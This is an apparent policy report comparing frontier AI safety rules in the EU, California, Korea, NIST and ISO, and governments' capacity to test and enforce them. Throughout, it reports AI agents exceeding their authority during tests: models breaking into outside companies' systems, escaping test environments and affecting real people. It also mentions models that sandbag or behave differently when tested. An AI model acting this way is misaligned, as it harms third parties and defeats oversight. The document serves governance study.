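| Names severe hazards? | Yes, four | Yes, three | Yes, in a list of risks to consider | Barely; a companion profile lists weapons information | No |
| Requires tests of the model? | Yes, at the state of the art | Only those in the developer's own framework | Asks for them | Recommends measurement, with no set test | No set test; the organization plans its own checks |
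| Sets a failure condition? | Yes, at a level the developer chooses | No | No | No; leaves risk tolerance to the organization | Only for the management system |
| Requires outside testers? | Yes, with two exceptions | No; the developer discloses how far it used them | Encourages them | Suggests them as one option | No; outside auditors check procedures |
| Covers models used only inside the developer? | Partly | Yes, through confidential summaries | Partly, through testing during development | If the organization chooses | If the organization includes them |

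A country that cites either of the two texts on the right therefore gets very little that is specific to frontier models. Those two texts are also the easiest for a government to adopt, because they apply to local companies and one comes from a body that trade law favors.

### Which hazards they name

Every signatory of the EU code must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from a list that includes major accidents and concentration of power, but may conclude that their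 model poses none of them.

SB 53 covers roughly the same risks except for manipulation, but its casualty and damage thresholds apply to a single incident. If a model helped ten thousand people commit small frauds, the total loss could exceed $1 billion without any of the frauds counting as catastrophic. In a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, summarized by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues identified this as a gap in incident reporting because related incidents that are each below the threshold can't be added up. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses.

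According to Schwab and colleagues, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of near misses in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Under the California Legislature's definition, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A developer probably would not have had to report most such events to California, or to a country that copied its definition.

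Under the Hiroshima code, developers should pay attention to weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models. NIST's framework is instead organized around the qualities of trustworthy AI. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists these as validity, safety, security, fairness and several others. They can be used to assess both a hiring tool and a frontier model, but the list doesn't direct anyone to check whether a model could help make a pathogen. NIST's July 2024 companion profile for generative AI comes closer because it includes information about such weapons among its twelve risks. A statute that cites the framework without the profile leaves out that risk.

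The EU code's definitions can also leave out risks that matter to a country borrowing it. Apart from the four named risks, a risk is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the Union market. For example, a model's safeguards might work in English and French but fail in the adopting country's main language. If few people in the EU speak that language, the code gives a signatory little reason to look for the problem. A country that transplants the code into its own law could replace "Union market" with its own name, but a country that only refers to the code adopts the original wording.

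### Tests, limits and outside testers

The EU code has by far the most detailed testing rules. Before releasing a model, a signatory must evaluate it for each systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal something unexpected. Testers must make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, known as elicitation. This includes matching the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and reducing the chance that it deliberately underperforms. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The signatory then reports the results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the office can interpret the scores itself.

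The developer compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable even after allowing for a safety margin, the developer may not proceed. It must restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

This is a real failure condition, but the developer sets the level. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers fix the tiers beforehand, because they then cannot accept more risk when a release is due. Even so, two signatories with equally capable models could make opposite decisions about release and both be following the code. The code's opening objectives also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a country that treated adherence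 as proof of compliance with its own law would be more lenient than the EU.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it defines dangerous capabilities, assesses them, applies safeguards and reviews all this before deployment. It must then follow that framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This usefully makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the statute sets no minimum for what the framework must promise, and a developer can change it materially as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A country that borrows the statute would get no limit on what developers may release.

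The texts also differ on who does the testing. Signatories of the EU code must bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risk has already been found acceptable. The comparison can also be a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, even if it has not been through the code's full assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The second applies if the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

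California requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that involved no third parties appears to comply by saying so. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. Those audits would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, without testing the model itself. The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the law.

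### Models that stay inside the developer

A model can cause severe harm before anyone sells it, for example if someone steals it or it escapes its developer's control while doing research. The EU code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and its rule against proceeding when risk is unacceptable covers development and internal use as well as sale. Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, but the full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. The AI Act itself applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. It is therefore unclear how much of the code covers a model that a company uses for years but never sells.

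SB 53 is stronger here. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments removed the internal assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. The statute lets California share incident reports with the federal government and state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. A country that copied the clause would have to persuade the developer to send it summaries too.

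Borrowed standards may be hard to apply to models that only their developer can use. Most product laws apply to things that a company offers on the local market, and these models aren't on any market. Even if the borrowed text fully covers internal models, there could be nothing in the adopting state for it to apply to.

The EU code requires signatories to protect their models from theft by insiders and outside groups. It defines the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Signatories must also plan for "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign intelligence services, but the code sets no level of protection against them. The security duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but each release of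 a stronger downloadable model reduces the number of models that signatories have to protect.

### What a management-system certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's quality management standard. An organization decides which of its activities the system will cover. It writes an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks by criteria it has chosen, and selects controls from an annex, explaining any it leaves out. It then audits itself, has its managers review the results, and corrects any problems. A certification auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organization does all this.

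Two developers with identical procedures can both get the certificate, even if only one of them has a model that can give useful help with a biological weapon. Both assess their risks, record the results and hold the required meetings, and the auditor has no reason to test either model. If one company releases a much stronger model a month after the audit, its certificate remains valid because its procedures haven't changed.

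The auditor may well find a risk assessment that covers biological weapons, if the company has chosen to do one. The certificate is then evidence that the company follows its own process, but not that its limit was sensible or its test was good. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software engineers, points to an official table matching ISO 42001 with NIST's framework. Adopting both would give a country a more complete account of how an organization should manage risk, but would still not set a capability level at which a developer must stop.

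These procedures are still useful. A developer cannot report an incident that nobody recorded, and a regulator needs someone at the company who can answer questions. Both the EU code and SB 53 require this kind of internal governance alongside their rules on risk assessment. It is a mistake to substitute the certificate for those rules. A management standard is a much better fit for a hospital or bank that uses AI but has no frontier model to test.

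### One model under several laws

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model would need 6 × (4×10^11) × (2.1×10^13), or about 5×10^25, operations.

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations is at five times the EU's threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. If the developer has signed the Commission's code, it must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. It must also test for the four named risks, look for outside evaluators and send the AI Office a report.

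In Korea, the same model reaches only half the compute threshold, so it fails the three-part test regardless of the other two conditions. Under these rules, the developer does not have to give the science ministry a risk assessment for it, even if the model is very good at designing pathogens.

A model trained with 2×10^26 operations would still have to meet those conditions. In their final form, they require that the model use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). Fundamental rights are an odd measure of frontier risk because the phrase more naturally suggests discrimination or surveillance than a mass-casualty attack, although such an attack obviously violates the right to life. A developer could also dispute whether a merely possible attack is a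 "likely" impact. The cutting-edge condition could release a model from the duties once better models appear, even though its capabilities would be just as dangerous as before.

Korea's drafters took the American figure of 10^26 into account. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, criticizes them for choosing a figure ten times higher than the alternative and describes the choice as part of a wider effort to cover as few companies as possible. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in Korea or abroad met the standard. That may no longer be true, because the 2026 mapping of middle powers used the same figure to decide which countries host a frontier developer. But enforcement has barely begun. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters,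 says Korea will generally delay investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm.

The model is also below California's threshold, so a country that adopted SB 53 would miss it at first. But both thresholds count later training. If the developer spent another 6×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26, which is over both thresholds. A foreign regulator could not detect this independently. The California Legislature recognized the problem in principle, since SB 53's annual review must consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

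Now suppose three local companies build on the original model in a country that borrowed only the EU's high-risk system categories. The first sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Employment is a high-risk area, so the company has to manage the tool's risks and show that it works as intended, which in practice means checking for problems such as inaccuracy and bias. The second sells software that helps a power station run more efficiently. Critical infrastructure is also on the EU's list, but only for safety components, and the narrower definition the EU adopted in 2026 excludes software whose only purpose is to optimize performance. The third offers a general chat and coding assistant, which fits none of the categories.

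None of the three companies has to find out whether the model could help someone attack the power station. The first company's tests concern job applicants, and the second may have no duty to test. The third sells the product an attacker would use to get that help, but its customer could be a criminal whose use of the product doesn't legally count as deploying an AI system. The model triggered a full risk assessment in Brussels, but no one in the adopting country has to assess the capability that made it notable.

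### How a borrowed text ages

All these results depend on the wording in force on a given day, which can change quickly, as it did with the EU's Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of products subject to the full high-risk rules, leaving it to separate legislation.

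The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking conformity as a reason. These delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

The US revision had a more political origin. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, more than 240 organizations contributed to the framework over 18 months. In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 is being revised, according to NIST's website.

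The table compares two versions of a hypothetical law that an adopting state passed in January 2025. Both versions apply NIST's framework and the EU's high-risk duties, with the EU's start dates. The static version names the AI Act as published in 2024 and version 1.0 of the framework. The dynamic version adds "as amended from time to time" to both references.

| Date | What the standard-setter does | Static reference | Dynamic reference |
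|---|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | The White House tells NIST to revise the framework | Version 1.0 applies | Version 1.0 applies until NIST replaces it |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus | No change | No legal change, but firms have a reason to wait |
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect | The old dates and definitions remain | The new dates and the narrower "safety component" take over |
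| August 2, 2026 | The EU's original start date passes | Duties for stand-alone systems begin | No high-risk duties begin |
| December 2, 2026 | New EU bans on AI-made sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images apply | No new ban | The bans apply |
| December 2, 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone systems begin | Duties are 16 months old | Duties begin |
| August 2, 2028 | EU duties for AI in regulated products begin | Duties are a year old | Duties begin |
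| No date yet | NIST publishes its revision | Version 1.0 still applies | The revised text applies |

The static version is stronger on paper for those sixteen months, but companies would have to prove conformity before the European standards were ready, in a country with even fewer qualified assessors than the EU has. The regulator might demand evidence that nobody could produce, or quietly decide not to ask for it. The dynamic version would avoid this problem, though Europe would have made the decision to wait. The adopting state might well have made the same choice for the same reasons.

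Dynamic references can weaken a country's law, but they can also make it stricter, as the December 2026 bans show. It can also be unclear which texts they cover. If NIST calls its revision version 2.0, a court may have to decide whether it amends the old edition or is a different document.

Neither episode did much to weaken protections against frontier risk. The Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk uses but left the duties for the most capable models on their existing schedule. According to White & Case, it also expanded the AI Office's supervisory powers. The topics the White House told NIST to remove do not include weapons or cyberattacks. They do include misinformation, which overlaps with the EU code's category of harmful manipulation, so a country relying on NIST for that risk could lose some of the little coverage it had. A future amendment could also change a rule on frontier models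 just as quickly.

Static references are a more predictable problem for those rules. A threshold in operations is a substitute for a measure of capability, and the same capability takes fewer operations as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 5×10^25 in 2026, and the model in the example would have it and still fall under the Korean and Californian thresholds. By 2028, 1.25×10^25 would be enough. The California Legislature anticipated something like this when it found in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Even if California's annual review led to a new threshold, a country with a static reference to the 2025 text would keep the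 old one unless it ran its own review.

Adopting a fixed edition does less harm when its requirements are open-ended. The EU code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, and names no particular benchmark. A static reference to the July 2025 edition would therefore still oblige a developer to use better tests in 2028, but the code's list of four named risks would stay the same. The adopting state would also need someone who knew what the state of the art was.

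### Should adopting states regulate uses instead?

One response is that adopting states are right to leave frontier models alone. Their people encounter AI as patients, job applicants and bank customers, so those are the settings where it harms them. The government can inspect and fine a hospital or bank and order it to stop using a tool, but it can't easily do any of this to a developer in California. Schwab and colleagues also describe Anton Leicht's argument that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over AI development as a strategic imperative. Many adopting states also care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about its gravest risks.

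This argument is persuasive for most everyday harm. A laboratory test of a frontier model reveals almost nothing about whether a triage tool works for the patients of a particular hospital, with its records and staff shortages. Rules on use can even limit frontier risk somewhat. A grid operator that keeps AI agents away from its control systems reduces the damage a misbehaving or hijacked agent could do, whatever the developer did. For models that anyone can download, local users may be the only people the regulator can reach.

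The argument is much weaker for the hazards named in the EU code and SB 53. Someone planning an attack will not apply for approval as a high-risk user, and may be in another country. A pathogen or a computer worm can cross a border even if no AI system has been deployed on the other side. Schwab and colleagues also point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training, that every product built on it inherits them, and that they are not visible from any single application. A regulator could therefore inspect every hospital and bank in the country without learning what the underlying model can do.

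States also have less need to choose between regulating uses and regulating models than the debate suggests. The new EU ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images applies to AI systems, but it also affects how developers build the underlying models. It covers systems intended to produce such material and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without reasonable safeguards. The listed safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. An adopting state could use the same structure for frontier hazards by prohibiting the sale of any assistant that foreseeably gives serious help with a biological weapon and lacks reasonable safeguards. This rule would apply to products on the state's own market and would not rely on a compute threshold that could go out of date. But the seller would need to know whether its assistant could give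 such help, and a local company renting a foreign model usually has neither the access nor the expertise to find out.

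## What does it take to enforce an evaluation standard?

To enforce an evaluation standard, a regulator has to get evidence about a model, test it or have someone reliable test it, and act if the model fails. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU has a body that can do all three.

Suppose an adopting state has banned the sale of any assistant that gives serious help with a biological weapon, and a foreign developer files a one-page statement that its model "gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon". To check that claim fully, the regulator needs the legal power to demand evidence, access to the model before release, expert testers, computing power, secure handling of results, a threshold for failure, and the power to restrict the model. A state missing one of these can usually still do something useful.

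A model gives meaningful help if a person gets further with it than with a search engine and a textbook. Human uplift testing measures that difference. Schwab and colleagues found such testing in only two texts, the EU's code of practice and a 2024 description of the UK AI Security Institute's methods.

### Getting the evidence

The EU has had strong powers to demand evidence since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

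A request for evidence can help a company find problems before anyone outside it reviews that evidence. The AI developer Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

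A state with no legal power over a developer can still ask it questions and sometimes get answers, as METR did with Anthropic. It has more leverage as a customer. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete testing check sheets, covering checks before release and after a major update. A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore them. A state can also open a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the EU has done, though few of a foreign developer's employees are likely to know about it.

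Even strong powers are of little use to a regulator that doesn't know what to ask about. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect only the following month.

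Early access matters because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The European Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The UK institute depends on an invitation and did not get one for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as Martino Lena notes.

A state without early access to a model can test the public version on release day, but that version normally has its safeguards switched on. If it refuses a question about a pathogen, testers can't tell whether the model can't answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. In the second case, someone who later bypasses the safeguards may get the answer. The state can at least keep the model out of its own ministries and laboratories until testing is finished.

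### Running the test

Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes people who know laboratory work with pathogens and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. Their judgment affects the score. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that refuses may well be able to help. Martino Lena considers it defensible to risk overestimating a model's capability rather than underestimating it. A developer that counted refusals as failures could report a much lower score for an equally capable model, and a regulator without an expert might compare the two scores as if they measured the same thing.

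The size of the test matters as well. Suppose 10 percent of volunteers can complete a planning task using the internet alone, and access to the model raises that to 20 percent. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 20 people in each group, it would miss the difference more than four times in five. The developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant help, even though the model had doubled the success rate.

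A ministry that can't afford such a trial can still hire a university biologist and a statistician for a week to examine the design of the developer's trial. They could not rerun it, but they would notice if it used a sample as small as 20.

Automated tests are cheaper than human trials, but they must be repeated many times, which takes computing power. In a UK test of cyber skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If every run carried the same risk, a tester who could afford only five runs would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no run go out of scope.

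To test a model that runs on the developer's computers, the regulator needs a budget for usage but not its own hardware. However, the developer may be able to see the test questions. A downloadable model avoids this problem but needs more equipment. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up about 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no memory for running the model. A state can rent the chips it needs for a few days or, if that isn't possible, ask the developer for complete records of a random sample of test runs and pay people to read them.

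A regulator needs to secure both the results and the test itself. A detailed record of a model's correct answers about pathogens would help an attacker, so a regulator that stores it carelessly adds to the risk it is trying to measure. The test can also cause harm directly. The UK institute deliberately allowed internet access in the Mythos 5 test, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, an outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the open internet. Both testers were specialists, so a ministry running its first evaluation on a borrowed server should expect to make similar mistakes.

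A state without a secure facility can send its experts to someone else's. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Hungary has similarly proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers. The experts could take home their conclusions and leave the dangerous details behind, but a developer has little obvious reason to offer such access to every small country that asks.

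### Deciding what counts as failure, and acting on it

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the help was "meaningful". Most testing rules don't set a threshold for failure, so the developer usually decides, and it can later change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy since its previous report. An update can be an improvement, but a regulator that relies on the developer's threshold has to check each change.

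A state with no threshold of its own could hold the developer to the threshold that developer had published on a particular date, and require it to explain any later change. Alternatively, the state could set a simple threshold, for example that a model fails if it raises beginners' success rate on a specified task by ten percentage points. Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed standards while the technology moves so fast. She proposes instead that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgment calls, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers would have to explain each decision in the same place, so that outsiders could compare them.

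A small state would need few resources to use such a list, and it would have revealed that developers count refusals differently. But it wouldn't give a regulator a threshold for stopping a sale. For a hazard as severe as a biological weapon, a crude threshold seems better than none, provided somebody revises it regularly.

The last requirement is the power to restrict the model. The AI Office can have a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum fine under Korea's AI act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

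A state that can't impose a meaningful fine may still be able to stop local companies from selling the model, and to order its banks, hospitals and ministries not to use it. A state without even those powers can publish a warning and send its findings to a regulator with more power. None of this would stop a determined person from reaching the model through a foreign connection or running a downloaded copy.

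### Bodies that can test and bodies that can punish

Most governments have assigned testing to one body and given the power to punish to another body or to none. Schwab and colleagues counted nine dedicated AI regulators in their sample, five of which have no enforcement powers: the safety institutes of the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia. The institutes of Singapore, Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France also have none.

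| Body | Staff or money | Can it demand evidence? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models (2026) | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | No, developers choose what to submit | No |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million over five years (2024 budget) | No | No |
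| Korea's AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch (2024) | No, but developers above the compute threshold send risk assessments to the science ministry | No, but the science ministry can order corrections and fine |

The figures come from different years and don't measure quite the same things. Those for Canada and Korea are plans, and both countries may since have spent or hired more. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the EU's unit in July 2026. The UK had almost three times as many technical staff in 2025, but its institute has no statutory mandate and can't make a developer change anything.

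There is a reasonable case for separating testing from enforcement. Engineers may speak more openly to a tester who can't fine their employer, and a government can set up a research institute much faster than it can pass a law. The UK institute has tested many frontier models this way. But a developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, as the institute found with Mythos 5.1, and a tester that finds a serious problem can't require anyone to act on it.

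Countries with enforcement powers often have the opposite problem. Vietnam's regulator can demand technical files from a company under inspection, but the company may be renting a model whose test results it has never seen. EU member states share enforcement of the AI Act with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. The delay affects frontier models less than the high-risk uses that member states supervise, but adopting states have mostly borrowed the act's rules on those uses.

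The institute and the regulator could work together as separate bodies if a statute required the institute to report any failed test to the regulator, and the regulator to publish a decision within, say, 30 days. That would cost almost nothing, and the institute would still not have to punish anyone. Developers might then be less willing to volunteer their models for testing, so the statute would also need to make testing compulsory.

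Canada seems to be adding testers without doing this. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the national research council had been advertising for a frontier-model evaluation function. California is also short of capacity, although it is home to several frontier developers and has a law in force. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the results, and concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system.

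### How ready are countries to enforce?

The broadest comparison of government capacity is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. A team led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The evidence on laws and institutions runs to August 31, 2026, and that on actions such as investigations starts in January 2024.

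The team grouped the questions under 22 capabilities and rated each country S, A, B, C or D on each one, with S the highest. It based these tiers on fixed conditions rather than points. On laws and policies, for instance, a country with a national AI strategy and a code of ethics gets a C. A binding AI rule raises it to a B, and such a rule plus an investigation or penalty involving a specific AI product raises it to an A. The team treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and publishes no overall scores or rankings.

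| Capability | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modeling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | Over 40% |
| Adversarial testing, system evaluation and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Recognizing certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
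| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Countries are therefore much more likely to have a system for writing standards than one for stopping a model that fails them. About a fifth of the 24 countries in the sample is only five, and the sample includes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, and the UK, which has a large institute. So for testing, the share is probably even lower among adopting states.

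Some of the scores overstate how much a country tests models or enforces rules itself. Two of the questions under independent verification are whether the country accredits bodies that certify management systems and whether local organizations hold certificates. A country could meet both through ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone having tested a model. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so these countries get credit for rules on frontier models that the AI Office enforces for them.

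Other features could make countries look less prepared than they are. A "no" means only that the team found nothing in the public sources it searched, which puts countries with poor official websites at a disadvantage. The thirteen high-income countries did better overall, while the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were about level with each other. Three countries are too few to support a conclusion about poorer countries in general. The contributors also included companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments measure readiness. Still, Schwab and colleagues used a different method and mostly different questions, and they also found that governments had built institutions faster than they had given them powers.

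### What outside experts found in Anthropic's private evidence

Anthropic's August report has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. In the public version, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, is METR's assessment of that rating, based only on the internal version.

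Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

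A reader of the public version would have seen the same rating but could have put too much trust in one of the reasons for it. Those reasons affect how long the rating stays valid. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, the next model may be safe too, but if it is low because the current model isn't capable enough to do great harm, the rating could be out of date as soon as a stronger model arrives. A foreign regulator that approved the model based on the public rating would not know to reassess the risk that soon.

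Jurkovic and colleagues had less independence than a regulator would want. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR got much more access when it later reviewed a different section, on the risk that AI takes over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15.

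METR's greater access did not give others much more access to the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help competing developers. The evaluators could share their main conclusions and describe the redactions in general terms. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a regulator that saw all of it might still have been unsure.

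These reviews covered one company, which had agreed to them, and did not concern biological weapons. They are still the closest available example of what an outside check of a developer's safety claim can add.

### Is it enough to read foreign reports well?

A small regulator might argue that it doesn't need a laboratory because the EU, the UK and METR already test or review frontier models. It could instead hire two or three people who can interpret evaluations well, and act on what others publish.

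Good readers would catch many of the problems in a developer's safety report. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and objected to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and to an argument that overlooked the effects of AI speeding up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A capable analyst in any ministry could have raised most of these objections. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which may have been harder to see from outside.

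Reading can also turn up facts that the headlines miss. Most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating. But as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out, Anthropic disclosed in a later chapter that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' chats for eleven months. A regulator checking the claim about biological weapons should read that chapter. It could then ask the developer whether the filters cover every version sold in its own country. Local companies could help check the answer.

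But the readers would have missed the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. They would also have missed the fourth security incident for as long as Anthropic didn't know about it. They could not tell that a developer had made little effort to bring out a model's abilities in a test unless the report described the method in detail. They would also learn nothing about a risk that nobody abroad had examined, such as safeguards that fail in the local language. Models can also recognize some tests and behave differently in them, so a submitted score may mislead even a careful reader. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its assessment.

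Some of these gaps are easy to narrow if the readers can ask questions. For an earlier review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) received non-public evidence that included passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A small team could handle that amount of material without any computing power. If a state has the resources for only part of the full check, a legal power to demand such answers, with a few people able to understand them, is probably more useful than a small laboratory of its own. The language problem is an exception, since a few native speakers with ordinary access to the product could test for it in an afternoon.

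## What happened when countries relied on foreign safety standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Countries that rely on foreign safety checks for aircraft, cars and medical devices usually get safe products without building their own laboratories. But when a foreign check fails, every country that relies on it is affected, and most of them learn of the failure from someone else. Investigators have documented three such failures in detail.

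| | Boeing 737 MAX | Volkswagen diesels | PIP breast implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other countries borrowed | The US approval of the design | European limits, laboratory test and approvals | The European certificate |
| Who did the checking | Largely Boeing employees acting for the US regulator | Testing firms, sometimes in carmakers' own laboratories | A German certification company, on announced visits |
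| What they missed | Software that could push the nose down | Software that recognized the test | Industrial silicone in place of the approved gel |
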